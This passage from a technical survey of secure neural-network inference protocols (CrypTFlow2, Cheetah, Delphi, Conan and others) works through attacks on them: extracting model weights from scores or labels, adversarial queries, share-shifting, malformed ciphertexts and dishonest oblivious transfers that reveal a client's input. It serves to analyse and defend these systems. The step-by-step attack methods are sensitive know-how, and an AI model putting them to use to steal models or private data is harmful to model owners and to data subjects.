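The parties do the same for the other block, both for "less than" and for "equal". They combine the answers with logical ANDs on the shared bits. Each AND uses random bits that the parties also produce by oblivious transfer. Longer numbers have more blocks, so the parties combine the answers for neighbouring blocks in pairs until one remains. Two more oblivious transfers then turn the shared sign into shares of either the original value or zero.

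This method needs much less communication because it doesn't send an encrypted table for every logic gate. Rathee and colleagues calculated that a ReLU modulo 2³² needs 3,298 bits, compared with 32,256 for a garbled circuit. However, it takes seven rounds instead of two. With a prime modulus, finding the sign takes two comparisons instead of one, though the parties can do some of the work once for both. The same comparison protocol also reduces the communication needed for exact division. Averaging 49 numbers, as some image networks do near the end, takes 5,570 bits, compared with 302,336 for a garbled circuit.

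CrypTFlow2 has two versions of its protocol for linear layers. One uses homomorphic encryption and a prime modulus. The other uses oblivious transfer and a power-of-two modulus, and it needs less computation but much more communication. Rathee and colleagues found that the homomorphic version was always faster between distant machines, while neither version was consistently better on a local network.

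CrypTFlow2 was the first two-party system to run networks as large as ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. On smaller networks for CIFAR-10, it was 20 to 30 times faster than the best earlier system and used less than a tenth of the communication. It does not rely on a separate preprocessing phase, so these gains do not come from moving work to an earlier stage.

### Cheetah: encrypted linear layers without rotations

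Cheetah (2022) keeps the general design of CrypTFlow2 but makes both linear and nonlinear layers more efficient. In the linear layers, it eliminates rotations, which were by far the slowest operation in Gazelle. It treats lists of numbers as the coefficients of polynomials, so multiplying two polynomials also adds up the products the layer needs.

For example, the input (2, 1) becomes the polynomial 2 + X. The server writes the weights (3, −1) in reverse order, as −1 + 3X. Their product is

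(2 + X)(−1 + 3X) = −2 + 5X + 3X².

The coefficient of X is 5, which is the weighted sum the layer should produce. The server computes it with a single multiplication under encryption, without moving numbers between slots.

The other two coefficients, −2 and 3, are by-products that the client must not see. Each is one weight multiplied by one input, so a client that knew its input could work out both weights. Cheetah's server sends back only the output coefficients, masked as usual. Leaving out the others also reduces communication.

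The version of CrypTFlow2 that uses homomorphic encryption relies on Gazelle's packing, which needs a prime modulus, so it has to use the less efficient form of ReLU. Cheetah's polynomial encoding works with a power-of-two modulus, so it can combine homomorphic encryption with the more efficient form.

For the non-linear layers, Cheetah uses a newer kind of oblivious transfer, in which the parties exchange short random seeds and expand them locally into millions of transfers. It also simplifies the division that follows each multiplication by leaving out the correction to the last binary digit that exact division requires. It still prevents the large errors that occur when shares wrap around the modulus, so the remaining error is tiny. This is a smaller compromise than the local rescaling that Rathee and colleagues objected to.

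Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Cheetah* that ResNet-50 took less than 2.5 minutes over a long-distance connection and sent 2.3 gigabytes of data. By their measurements, this was about 5.6 times faster than CrypTFlow2 with 12.9 times less communication, which implies about 30 gigabytes for CrypTFlow2. Cheetah's code uses the same interface as CrypTFlow2's, so developers can still write a network in TensorFlow and translate it with CrypTFlow's compiler.

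The early timings are mainly of historical interest. MiniONN needed nine minutes in total for an image of 32 by 32 pixels, and five years later Cheetah classified a far larger image with a far larger network in less than a third of that time. Cheetah's figures date from 2022, and newer systems have turned to transformers and hardware accelerators. As the table shows, all six designs assume semi-honest parties.

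| System | Parties | Linear layers | Non-linear layers | Preprocessing | Assumed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniONN (2017) | Two | Ordinary arithmetic on masked inputs | Garbled circuits, with straight-line pieces for smooth functions | Encrypted products of weights and random vectors | Semi-honest |
| Gazelle (2018) | Two | Homomorphic encryption with few rotations | Garbled circuits | Garbling | Semi-honest |
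| Delphi (2020) | Two | Ordinary arithmetic on masked inputs | Garbled circuits for ReLU, multiplication on shares for quadratic functions | All homomorphic encryption, garbling and the client's wire labels | Semi-honest |
| CrypTFlow with Porthos (2020) | Three | Multiplication on shares, with random numbers from the helper | Comparisons with the helper's assistance | No separate phase | Semi-honest, with no collusion |
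| CrypTFlow2 (2020) | Two | Homomorphic encryption or oblivious transfer | Comparisons by oblivious transfer | No separate phase | Semi-honest |
| Cheetah (2022) | Two | Homomorphic encryption without rotations | Comparisons by a cheaper form of oblivious transfer | No separate phase | Semi-honest |

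## What does a client learn about the model while following the rules?

In all six of these designs, a semi-honest client is supposed to learn nothing beyond the prediction and some public information. But the public information covers nearly everything about the model except the weights, and the client can learn the weights too if it requests enough predictions. Careless implementations can also leak information through the noise or rounding errors in the messages.

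### What counts as public

For SecMoE, Shen and colleagues give the client's simulator the following public information: the encryption parameters and public key, the number of layers and experts, the size or type of each layer, and the activation functions. Because the simulator starts with this information, the proof cannot show that the protocol hides any of it.

The server in SecMoE also publishes its formula for GeLU, a smooth variant of ReLU common in language models. The formula returns zero for inputs up to −5, uses four quadratic pieces between −5 and 3, and returns the input unchanged above 3. Publishing it is harmless because the same formula works for any model that uses GeLU.

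Diaa and colleagues also publish the range of numbers used in the computation and the training set's mean and standard deviation. The client probably needs the mean and standard deviation because image classifiers usually take inputs that have had the mean subtracted and then been divided by the standard deviation. But the server could keep both numbers to itself, because subtracting and dividing by constants is a linear operation that it can usually build into the weights of the first layer.

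The other items are harder to hide, because the client takes part in every non-linear layer. It must know how many shares to enter, so it knows the layer's size. It can tell a ReLU from max-pooling because the two use different protocols, and it can count the layers. It also needs the modulus to compute with its shares.

Padding could hide some of this. The server can add dummy neurons with zero weights to a layer, so that the client learns only an upper bound on the layer's size. It can also add dummy layers after a ReLU that multiply each value by one and apply ReLU again. These layers change nothing, because the values after a ReLU are never negative. However, the parties must process every dummy ReLU like a real one, so padding a network to twice its width would roughly double the communication for its ReLUs.

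### Noise in the encrypted results

The noise in homomorphic encryption can reveal the weights. Suppose a simplified scheme stores each number as a multiple of 1,000 plus a little noise, then hides the total from anyone without the key. The client encrypts 2 with a noise of 3, so the hidden total is 2,003. The server multiplies this by its weight, 7, to get 14,021, subtracts a mask of 5, stored as 5,000, and returns 9,021. The mask changes only the thousands, so when the client decrypts the result, it sees a noise of 21 and can divide by its original noise of 3 to recover the weight.

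The client decrypts 9,021 and rounds it to 9, which is its share. Its software would normally discard the remaining 21, but a semi-honest client may keep everything it sees. The mask hid the product, 14, but not the noise. Since the client knows its own noise was 3, it can divide 21 by 3 to get the weight, 7.

In a real layer, the noise in each output is a weighted sum of many noise values that the client chose. Each query gives the client an equation for the weights behind that output, so about a thousand queries would be enough to recover a thousand weights. A careless protocol's proof misses this leak because it treats the client as if it received only the rounded number.

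The server can hide this noise by adding much larger noise of its own, a measure called noise flooding. Suppose the server adds a random number between −400 and 400 to the result. The remainder could now be anything from −379 to 421, so one query reveals very little. But a client that saw a few thousand such remainders could work out where the range begins and ends, so real flooding uses noise billions of times larger than the noise it has to hide. This requires bigger ciphertexts, which increases communication. The server also adds a fresh encryption of zero, so that the random parts of the ciphertext don't depend on the weights either. With both measures at full strength the leak is negligible, so the problem lies with implementations that omit or weaken them.

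Narasimhan warns of a different leak, which threatens the client. In CKKS, an encryption scheme for approximate arithmetic, anyone who sees both an encrypted result and its exact decryption may be able to recover the secret key. A laboratory that computes an encrypted score for a hospital already has the encrypted result, so the hospital should not send back the exact number it decrypted.

### Rounding errors

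Fixed-point division can leak too, if each party simply rescales its own share. Suppose the modulus is 10,000 and the parties have to divide a hidden value of 1,250 by 100. The client's share is 3,430 and the server's is 7,820, which stands for −2,180. Each party drops the last two digits of its number, leaving 34 and −21, which add up to 13. If the client's share had been 3,470, the server's would have stood for −2,220, and the same hidden value would have given 34 − 22 = 12.

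Either answer is close enough to 12.5. The objection is to the security proof, which treats the choice between them as random rounding. The result is actually the higher number exactly when the last two digits of the client's share are lower than those of the hidden value. A client that holds the share 3,430 and later learns that the result was 13 knows the value was between 1,231 and 1,330. With truly random rounding, it would know only that the value was between 1,201 and 1,399. A simulated run would lack this link between the share and the result, so a test could distinguish it from a real run, and the proof fails as written.

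Defenders of the method reply that only the proof needs repair. They can define an ideal go-between that rounds as the protocol does, according to the parties' shares, and then prove the protocol secure by that definition. This is a good answer for the middle of a network, where the results stay in shares and the client never sees them. It is less satisfying after the last layer, where the client sees the result and learns more than it should from the rounded score, though the extra information is tiny compared with the score itself. A designer who wants to avoid the argument can use CrypTFlow2's exact division.

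### A linear model in five queries

Both of those leaks can be fixed, but the client is supposed to receive the output. In October 2026, Narasimhan carried out the five-query attack on the laboratory's four-biomarker model. The hospital encrypts the input (0, 0, 0, 0), and the score it gets back is the constant that the model adds to its weighted sum. It then sends (1, 0, 0, 0) and subtracts the constant from the score to get the first weight. It finds the other three weights with three more queries.

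The hospital followed the protocol throughout, and the recovered numbers were within 1.2 × 10⁻¹³ of the true ones, which is as precise as the encryption scheme allows.

Narasimhan suggests several defences, including adding noise to the scores, limiting the number of queries, and using a non-linear scoring function. Narasimhan says that a non-linear function only makes extraction harder, and sometimes the added difficulty is small. For instance, if the model passes its weighted sum through a sigmoid, the client can apply the inverse function to the score and recover the sum.

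### Recovering a ReLU network from its scores

Networks with hidden layers are harder to extract, but Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) showed in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that it can be done. They list secure inference among the settings their attack covers, and remark that research on secure inference often assumes that predictions leak little.

The attack uses the fact that a ReLU network is made of straight pieces. As the client moves its input along a line, the score changes at a constant rate until some ReLU switches on or off, and then the rate changes abruptly. The small network from the earlier examples computes

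2 × ReLU(3x₁ − x₂) + 5 × ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂).

Suppose the client searches along a line and finds a bend at (1, 3), where the first ReLU's input is zero. The score there is 5. The client then changes x₁ by 0.1 in each direction and gets 4.6 and 6. These add up to 10.6, which is 0.6 more than the 10 they would add up to without a bend. Changing x₂ by 0.1 in each direction gives 5.5 and 4.7, an excess of 0.2. The first neuron's weight for x₁ is therefore three times as large in magnitude as its weight for x₂. When the client raises or lowers both inputs together by 0.1, it gets 4.9 and 5.5. The excess is 0.4, the difference between the two earlier ones, so the weights have opposite signs.

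The client now knows that the weights are (3, −1) or (−3, 1), up to a scale factor. The factor doesn't matter, because the next layer's weights can compensate for it. The client still has to find out which sign is right, a step called sign recovery. Once it has the whole first layer, it can compute that layer's output itself and repeat the procedure on the next one.

Carlini and colleagues used about 3 million queries to extract a digit-recognition network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons and about 100,000 parameters. The attack took less than an hour, and the copy's scores were within 2⁻²⁵ of the original's. Deeper networks were harder to extract because the attack recovered the neurons' signs by trying combinations, and each extra neuron in a layer doubles the number of combinations. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) replaced this search with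 a much faster method that also works for convolutional networks.

Deep networks were still hard to extract. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that complete attacks had in practice stalled at the third layer because the first step, which finds the weights without their signs, broke down. This was partly because the attacks treated bends from later layers as bends in the layer being extracted. After correcting this and other errors, Liu and colleagues extracted almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers, but those layers had only eight neurons each, and the copies closely matched the originals on 73% of the input space.

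These attacks assume that the client knows the architecture, can send any input and receives exact scores. The first two assumptions usually hold in secure inference, and the third often does. But the attacks also assume that the server computes with 64-bit floating-point numbers. SecMoE keeps only 18 binary digits after the point, so its numbers are accurate to about four millionths. Since extraction relies on very small differences between scores, it may take more queries on such a system than the published counts.

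The 2020 and 2023 attacks also depend on sharp bends in the activation function, so they do not work on smooth functions such as the sigmoid. Researchers have since published other attacks for some smooth functions.

### Recovering a network from labels alone

A server that returns only labels reveals much less. The client can still find the border between two labels by starting with an input on each side and repeatedly testing the midpoint. This border is also made of straight pieces, and it bends where a ReLU switches.

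Suppose the small network answers "high" when its score is above 10 and "low" otherwise. The border between the two answers follows the line −2x₁ + x₂ = 2 to the point (2, 6), and then the line −4x₁ + 3x₂ = 10. It bends there because the first ReLU switches on. The bends caused by any one neuron lie on a single flat surface in the space of all possible inputs to its layer, and the tilt of that surface gives the neuron's weights.

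Each point on the border takes dozens of queries to locate precisely, and the client needs many points. In the first label-only attack, published in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), the number of queries doubled with every additional neuron. In 2025, Carlini and a different group of colleagues published an attack whose query count grows only polynomially with the size of the network. They tested it on trained networks, but the tests used the model's internal values, which a real client would not have.

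Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found a gap in this claim. Some neurons in a trained network are almost always active. To recover a neuron's weights directly, the client has to see it switch on or off, which can take exponentially many queries for such neurons in deep layers. Ignoring such a neuron spoils the rest of the attack, because its output feeds into every later layer. They instead recover its weights indirectly, from bends caused by neurons in the next layer.

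Three papers in August and September 2026 then carried out some or all of the attack on trained networks. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, sped up the step that sorts bends by neuron. Their method took about a minute to sort 2,000 bends, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the 2025 method. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Normal Alignment*, worked on sign recovery and assumed that the client already had everything else. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, combined all the steps, using only labels. They recovered every neuron except those that were never or rarely active. The copies gave the same label as the originals on at least 98% of test inputs, though these inputs were random noise, not real images.

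| Work | Client sees | Network | What the attack recovered | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues (2020) | Scores | One hidden layer of 128 neurons | The whole network | 3 million |
| Chen and colleagues (2026) | Labels | LeNet-5, a small image classifier | Both convolutional layers | 2.1 billion |
| Tang and colleagues (2026) | Labels | Eight hidden layers of 64 | Signs only | 2.4 billion (estimate) |
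| Ito and colleagues (2026) | Labels | Four hidden layers of 16 | All active neurons | 5.3 billion |
| Ito and colleagues (2026) | Labels | Six hidden layers of 16 | All active neurons | 106 billion |

These query counts are prohibitive for a client of a secure-inference service. Gazelle took 0.03 seconds to classify a handwritten digit. At that rate, 3 million sequential queries would take about a day, 5.3 billion would take five years and 106 billion a century. A client could run queries in parallel, but the server would notice and could limit their number. A limit that allows normal use would not prevent the five-query attack on a linear model, but would easily stop any of the label-only attacks. Returning only labels is therefore a strong defence for now, at least against exact extraction. Extraction methods are improving quickly, but these networks are all far smaller than ResNet-50,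 which has 23 million parameters.

A simpler option for a client that doesn't need the exact weights is to collect predictions for ordinary inputs and train its own model to imitate them. *Gecko* accepts this as a consequence of offering predictions at all, and aims only to avoid making it easier. Diaa and colleagues likewise leave defenses to the model's owner, who can round the outputs or use training methods that limit what the model reveals about its training data.

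### Harmful inputs that break no rules

A client may want to fool the model rather than copy it. *RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, 2026) describes a face-recognition system that admits administrators. An attacker submits a photograph, looks at the scores, changes the image slightly and submits it again. If the change moved the scores in the right direction, the attacker keeps it. The attack starts with broad changes across the image and moves on to finer detail, because broad changes are more likely to work.

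On CIFAR-10 photographs, the attack made the model give the attacker's chosen label in 94% of cases, with about 200 queries on average. An older method succeeded in 74% of cases with about 300. Xue and colleagues say their attack needs three to eight times fewer queries than earlier ones, but here it saved only about a third. When any wrong label counted as success, it saved almost none. The experiment stopped each attempt after roughly 300 queries, or 100 for the easier goal, so it could not have shown the full claimed advantage.

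The paper calls this client malicious, although the client follows the protocol exactly. Every image it submits is a valid input, which the trusted go-between in the ideal version of the computation would also accept. Even a protocol with full malicious security would therefore allow the attack. A defence against harmful images, in turn, does not stop a client from altering its shares between layers to extract the weights. Ordinary queries are the baseline for comparison with that second attack.

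The proposed defence is to add random noise to the scores before the client receives them. The attacker has to compare two scores that differ only slightly, so a little noise often makes a bad change look good. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, a true difference of 0.05 appears with the wrong sign 36% of the time. The label rarely changes, because the highest score is usually well ahead of the next. If the gap is 0.5, the noise reverses their order only about once in 5,000 queries. When Xue and colleagues also trained the model with noise, it resisted 92% of attempts to produce a chosen label and 63% of attempts to produce any wrong one.

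An attacker can respond by submitting each image several times and averaging the scores. With three submissions per image, the model resisted only 84% of the attempts to produce a chosen label. With five, resistance returned to 92%, but only because the total number of queries was fixed, which left the attacker fewer for trying new changes. Xue and colleagues then used noise with an average of 3 instead of zero, and resistance to the three-submission attack rose to 91%. It is unclear why this would help, since a constant added to every score cancels out when the attacker compares two of them. An attacker with no limit on queries could probably still average the noise away.

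Noise also makes it harder to extract weights from scores, because extraction requires much finer measurements. A client would have to repeat each query 10 billion times to reduce noise of 0.1 to one millionth by averaging.

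## How can a participant cheat without being noticed?

A client can change a hidden value by any amount d by adding d to its own share. If the client holds c and the server holds s, the hidden value is x = c + s, and using c + d instead of c changes it to x + d. In the small network, a client that enters 63 instead of 62 turns the hidden 5 into a 6.

With a shift of d before a ReLU and e after it, the next layer receives ReLU(x + d) + e instead of ReLU(x).

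A client can cancel the effect of a ReLU by shifting the values before it and shifting them back afterwards. In the small network, the hidden values before the ReLU are 5 and −3. If the client adds 10 to both, they become 15 and 7, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Subtracting 10 afterwards restores 5 and −3. The attack by Lehmkuhl and colleagues relies on this trick.

Chen and Fan also use shifts to overwrite hidden values. If the client subtracts 40 from both hidden values, they become −35 and −43, and ReLU turns them into zeros. The client then knows that both are zero and can add any values it likes. If it adds 7 and 1, the last layer computes 2×7 + 5×1 = 19. The shift must not be too large, because a hidden value of −20 would become −60, which wraps around to 37, and ReLU would leave it unchanged. In real systems the modulus is usually far larger than the hidden values, so the client can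 use a large shift without causing this.

### Why the server sees nothing unusual

Encryption and oblivious transfer usually hide the client's share from the server.

In Delphi, the server gets a readable number after each ReLU, but the client's random vector masks it. In the earlier example, that vector was (12, 40) and the server decoded 90 for the first value. If the client enters 11 instead of 12, the server decodes 91. The server has no reason to expect 90, since every number was equally likely. The client still uses the share it prepared for 12, so the hidden value becomes 91 + 12 = 103, or 6 after wrapping. The client gets its labels during preprocessing, so it has to choose these shifts before the online phase.

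The number and size of the messages also stay the same. The prediction may be absurd, but the server can't notice because only the client receives it. The protocol's privacy guarantee rules out any test that would let the server detect a shift from these messages alone, because such a test would also reveal something about the client's numbers.

Chen and Fan therefore describe the service as a function with many more inputs than the designers intended:

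label = C(w; x, δy, δz)

Here w stands for the weights and x for the client's input. The list δy contains every shift before a non-linear layer, and δz contains every shift after one. For the small network, which returns a score, the function is

2 × (ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ + δy₁) + δz₁) + 5 × (ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂ + δy₂) + δz₂).

An honest client sets all the shifts to zero, but a dishonest one can choose them. MiniONN's CIFAR-10 network takes 3,072 numbers as input and has 173,056 ReLUs, so a dishonest client can choose 346,112 shifts, two per ReLU, in addition to its input. In the ideal version of the computation, the trusted go-between accepts only the client's input x.

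### Why a garbled circuit does not help

A garbled circuit doesn't prevent this. The client can't change what the circuit computes, but the circuit adds whatever two shares it receives and correctly computes the ReLU of their sum.

Lehmkuhl and colleagues locate the weakness in the oblivious transfer that gives the client its labels for the garbled circuit. Once the client has those labels, the garbled circuit is secure against a cheating client. But the oblivious transfer gives the client labels for whichever bits it requests, and cannot check that they belong to the client's share from the previous layer. A stronger oblivious transfer would ensure that the client gets only one label per input bit, but that label could still be for the wrong value.

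### What the client cannot do

The client doesn't know whether it is changing 5 into 6 or −3 into −2, because its share is random and independent of the hidden value.

The client also can't multiply the hidden value by a factor of its choice, because entering a false share only adds the difference between that share and the real one. Suppose it tries to double the hidden 5 by doubling its share, 62. That gives 124, or 27 after wrapping, and adding the server's 40 gives 67, which is 5 + 62, not 10. To double the hidden value, the client would have to add 5, which it doesn't know. It can multiply by zero after a ReLU, as in the overwriting trick, but only because the ReLU itself produces the zero.

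### When every deviation is a shift

A party can also cheat inside a calculation, for example by using one share in one place and a different share in another. In *Circuits Resilient to Additive Attacks with Applications to Secure Computation* (2015, the full version of a 2014 conference paper), Genkin, Ishai and colleagues treat the computation as a circuit whose wires carry numbers between additions and multiplications. They prove that in several semi-honest protocols, any cheating amounts to additive shifts, as if the cheating parties had added numbers of their choice to the wires.

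Multiplication shows why. Suppose the parties multiply the hidden values u = a + a′ and v = b + b′, where the client holds a and b and the server holds a′ and b′. The product is

uv = ab + a′b′ + a′b + ab′.

Each party can compute the product of its own two shares. To multiply one party's share by the other's, they use oblivious linear evaluation, in which one party enters two numbers, m and k, and the other enters n and receives mn + k.

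Suppose the client enters b + d for the mixed product a′b but uses the correct b everywhere else. This adds da′ to the result, which looks worse than a shift because it depends on the server's share. But a′ = u − a, so the result is

uv + d(u − a) = u(v + d) − da.

The client has added d to v before the multiplication and subtracted da afterwards. It knows both numbers, so these are two ordinary shifts.

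The theorem covers versions of the protocols by Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson and by Damgård and Nielsen, both of which require an honest majority. It also covers versions of the protocol by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, which doesn't require one and so works for two parties. For the versions of this last protocol, Genkin and colleagues assume that oblivious transfer or oblivious linear evaluation works perfectly.

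The linear layers of secure inference fit this description well. In Delphi's preprocessing, for example, the client enters r and receives Wr − s, which is oblivious linear evaluation on many numbers at once. But the main theorems assume arithmetic in a finite field, such as the numbers modulo a prime. Cheetah works modulo a power of two, so the theorems do not directly apply to it, although the simple argument about c + d still works.

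CrypTFlow2's comparisons let a cheating client do more than make the additive shifts that the theorem allows. In an oblivious transfer with two messages, whatever a cheating sender offers is a constant plus a multiple of the receiver's bit, so a false pair can still amount to additive shifts. The client's tables in CrypTFlow2 have 16 entries, and a cheating client can fill them with any function of four bits.

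Genkin and colleagues do not cover CrypTFlow's three-party protocol, Porthos, but its multiplications behave the same way. The main parties announce d = x − a and e = w − b. If one of them announces d + 1 instead, the formula gives xw + e + b = (x + 1)w, the product with x shifted by 1. Their closest result covers a dealer who hands out related random numbers and takes no further part. It holds if the adversary corrupts either the dealer or any of the other parties, but not both. The helper in Porthos also takes part in the comparisons, so the comparisons would need a separate proof.

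The theorem also does not extend to every semi-honest protocol. *Efficient Multi-Party Computation* (2015) points out that it fails for some faster protocols that pack several secrets into one set of shares. Those protocols need an honest majority with some margin, so a client and a server cannot use them without other parties.

Genkin and colleagues used their theorem to build a defence that runs the same semi-honest protocol on a modified circuit. This circuit computes a tag for every wire and makes the output random if a tag is wrong. It is larger than the original by only a constant factor. The chance that an attack succeeds is proportional to the size of the circuit divided by the size of the field, so a large network needs a large field. For Boolean circuits, they have only a weaker version, which detects wrong answers but may leak information when it reports one.

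### Malformed ciphertexts and dishonest transfers

All of this assumes that the encryption and oblivious transfers work perfectly. A client can also attack them directly, and then it isn't limited to shifts.

A dishonest client can exploit the noise in a ciphertext. As the earlier example showed, the server's weight multiplies the client's noise, and the server hides the result by adding larger noise of its own. But the server has to decide how much to add, and if the client uses more noise than normal, the server's noise may be too small to hide the result.

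Suppose a simplified scheme stores numbers as multiples of a million. An honest client's noise is at most 3, so the server adds a random number between −10,000 and 10,000 to hide the noise in the result. A dishonest client encrypts its share with a noise of 50,000. If the weight is 7, the noise in the result is between 340,000 and 360,000. The client divides this by 50,000, gets a number between 6.8 and 7.2, and rounds it to find the weight, 7.

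The server cannot measure the noise in a ciphertext without the key. Checking the client's share would not help either, since the share is correct and only its encryption is abnormal. The server could add enough noise to cover the worst case, which requires bigger ciphertexts. Or it could demand a zero-knowledge proof that the client formed the ciphertext properly, which would not reveal what is inside.

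Oblivious transfer can fail in a similar way. *Conan* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a common semi-honest version in which the receiver sends two public keys and the sender encrypts one message under each. An honest receiver draws one of the public keys at random and knows the secret key only for the other, so it can read only one message. A dishonest receiver can generate both public keys along with their secret keys and read both messages, and the sender cannot tell the difference.

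A client that obtained both labels for every bit of its share in Gazelle could run the garbled circuit on any share it liked and use the outputs to work out hidden values. In the small network, the output would stay the same for shares just below 57 and start to rise once the share passed 57. The client's real share is 62, so the hidden value must be 62 − 57 = 5. The claim that a client can only shift values therefore depends on using an oblivious transfer that is secure against a malicious receiver, as Conan does.

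### How a dishonest server can steal the input

The server can shift shares as easily as the client can, but it gains less by doing so. It already knows the weights and doesn't receive the prediction, so a shift only makes the prediction wrong. To learn the client's input, the server has to attack the tools that hide it.

A server that prepares the garbled circuits has long been able to cheat with a crude attack called selective failure. It offers a valid label for one value of an input bit and a useless label for the other. *Reuse It Or Lose It* (2015) notes that the server can learn up to one bit by seeing whether the computation works. But the computation sometimes fails, which might make the client suspicious.

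Chen and colleagues describe an attack that lets the server see a layer's output while leaving the answer correct. In Delphi, the circuit should compute the ReLU and subtract the client's random vector, so that the server decodes only the masked result. But the server supplies the labels that encode the vector's bits, and it can send the label for 0 every time, whichever bits the client chose. The circuit then subtracts nothing, and the server decodes the unmasked output. In the small network, it decodes (5, 0) instead of the masked (90, 57).

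The server knows the remaining weights, so it can now finish the computation by itself and get the correct score of 10. For the last linear layer, it uses zeros instead of its weights, so the two final shares add up to zero. It then adds 10 to its own share. The client receives the correct score and has no reason to suspect cheating.

The server hasn't recovered the input yet, because ReLU has replaced the −3 with 0. But a server that prepares the circuits could probably also leave out the ReLU. It would then have 5 and −3, and could solve 3x₁ − x₂ = 5 and −2x₁ + x₂ = −3 to get the input, (2, 1).

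Chen and colleagues show that the two-key trick also works against CrypTFlow2 and Cheetah, which don't use garbled circuits. In the step that selects either the original value or zero, the server is the receiver in an oblivious transfer. The difference between the client's two messages is the client's share, possibly with its sign flipped. A server that reads both messages can work out that share and add its own to get the hidden value. A stronger oblivious transfer would stop this attack, but not the one on Delphi.

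Chen and colleagues present these attacks as worked counterexamples, not experiments, but the steps are simple enough to be convincing. These attacks mean that a hospital using a semi-honest protocol relies on the laboratory's honesty to protect its patients' privacy, and correct predictions are no evidence that the laboratory is honest.

### When an outside server leaks the model

A company may own a model but rent someone else's computers to run it. *SONNI* (Sperling and Kulkarni, 2025) studies a three-party design for this case. The client encrypts its input, the model's owner encrypts the weights under a different key, and an outside server computes the prediction from both. Decrypting the result requires both keys, and the owner applies its key before the client does.

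The "Silver Platter" attack needs a server that colludes with the client. The server returns the encrypted weights instead of the encrypted prediction. The owner applies its key as usual, and the client decrypts the weights. The owner can't notice the swap because it never sees the decrypted result, and it can't ask to see it because the prediction is private to the client.

In one defence, the owner hides test values among the numbers in each ciphertext, in random positions that the server doesn't know. The client must report a hash (a short fingerprint) of the test results before the owner helps to decrypt the rest. If the server puts a stolen weight where a test result should be, the hash is wrong and the owner stops.

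Sperling and Kulkarni calculate that with two test values among 1,024 positions, a server that steals one weight at a time has a 1.5 × 10⁻²⁸ chance of getting all 32,768 weights of a small model unnoticed. Stealing part of the model is much easier. The chance of stealing any one weight unnoticed is 1,022 in 1,024, so the server has an 82% chance of stealing 100. With 512 test values, the chance of stealing even 10 is below one in a thousand, but the tests then take up half of every ciphertext.

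The defence doesn't support rotations, which Gazelle's packing needs. When a check fails, the owner can't tell whether the server or the client cheated.

### When the server uses a worse model than it promised

A laboratory might advertise an accurate model and run one that needs less computation. Even a protocol with full malicious security would allow this, because the server supplies the model as its own input and the trusted go-between would accept any weights.

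*Fusion* has the client secretly test whether the server is cheating. The client prepares several copies of each of its inputs, adds at least 100 public samples whose correct labels it knows, shuffles everything, and runs it all through an ordinary semi-honest protocol. The client accepts the answers only if the model is accurate enough on the public samples and gives the same answer for every copy of the same input.

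To falsify one answer, the server must pick out all the copies of that input and nothing else. With R inputs, B copies of each and T public samples, where T is at least B, its chance of success is at most

R / (number of ways to choose B items from RB + T).

For 8 inputs, 8 copies and 100 public samples, this is about one in 1.4 trillion. But the client has to run 164 inferences to get 8 answers. Larger batches need fewer copies, as the results for ResNet-50 over a long-distance connection show:

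| Inputs in the batch | Copies of each | Inferences per answer | Minutes per answer | Gigabytes (GiB) per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 20.5 | 34.2 | 39.9 |
| 32 | 7 | 10.1 | 16.9 | 19.7 |
| 128 | 6 | 6.8 | 11.3 | 13.2 |
| 512 | 5 | 5.2 | 8.7 | 10.1 |

With 512 inputs, Fusion takes 8.7 minutes per answer, slightly less than the 10.2 minutes for semi-honest CrypTFlow2. It is faster only because it runs on Cheetah, and it still takes about five times as long as Cheetah alone. The client also can't trust any answer until the whole batch is finished, which takes about three days.

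With 100 public samples, the accuracy test measured a model's accuracy to within about two percentage points of the true figure, so a slightly worse model could pass. A dishonest server could also pass the test by training a poor model on the same public samples.

Fusion has a more serious gap in privacy. Chen and colleagues object that a server can pass any check on its answers while stealing the input, as in the Delphi example. Fusion's proof of privacy against a malicious server reuses the simulator of the underlying semi-honest protocol, which is only guaranteed to work for a server that follows the rules. A hospital using Fusion can therefore check that its answers are right, but it has no guarantee that its patients' data stayed private.

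Conan is meant to protect both. The server first commits to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them. It then proves in zero knowledge that the committed model is accurate enough on a test set the client chose. During inference, tags on the server's shares and further proofs ensure that it uses the committed weights and computes correctly. Conan also reverses the usual roles for the non-linear layers. The client prepares the garbled circuits and the server evaluates them, so the server can no longer garble a false circuit.

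Over a long-distance connection, one inference took 11.4 seconds on a small digit-recognition network and 75.7 seconds on MiniONN's CIFAR-10 network. On a local network, Conan ran the CIFAR-10 network 67 times faster than Overdrive, a general-purpose protocol secure against malicious parties on both sides. The commitment and accuracy proof, which the server has to do only once, took less than 75 seconds for a single test image, but a useful estimate of accuracy needs many more images. Chen and colleagues did not test a network as large as ResNet-50.

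Conan assumes that the client is semi-honest. Only the server's shares carry tags, so a dishonest client could still shift its own shares. The client also prepares the garbled circuits, so it could garble a false one, as the server could in Delphi.

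## How does a cheating client recover the weights?

ReLU makes a neural network hard to extract. Without its non-linear layers, a network would reduce to weighted sums, which a client could solve as Narasimhan's hospital solved the four-biomarker model. A client that can shift hidden values can remove the ReLUs' effect during a query. Lehmkuhl and colleagues used this to recover weights from scores, and Chen and Fan later recovered them from labels alone.

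### Taking ReLU out of the network

The client uses the two tricks described earlier. It lets a hidden value through a ReLU unchanged by adding a large number before the ReLU and subtracting the same number afterwards. It silences a value by only subtracting a large number before the ReLU, so the next layer receives zero. In the small network, adding 20 is enough for any hidden value from −20 to 28.

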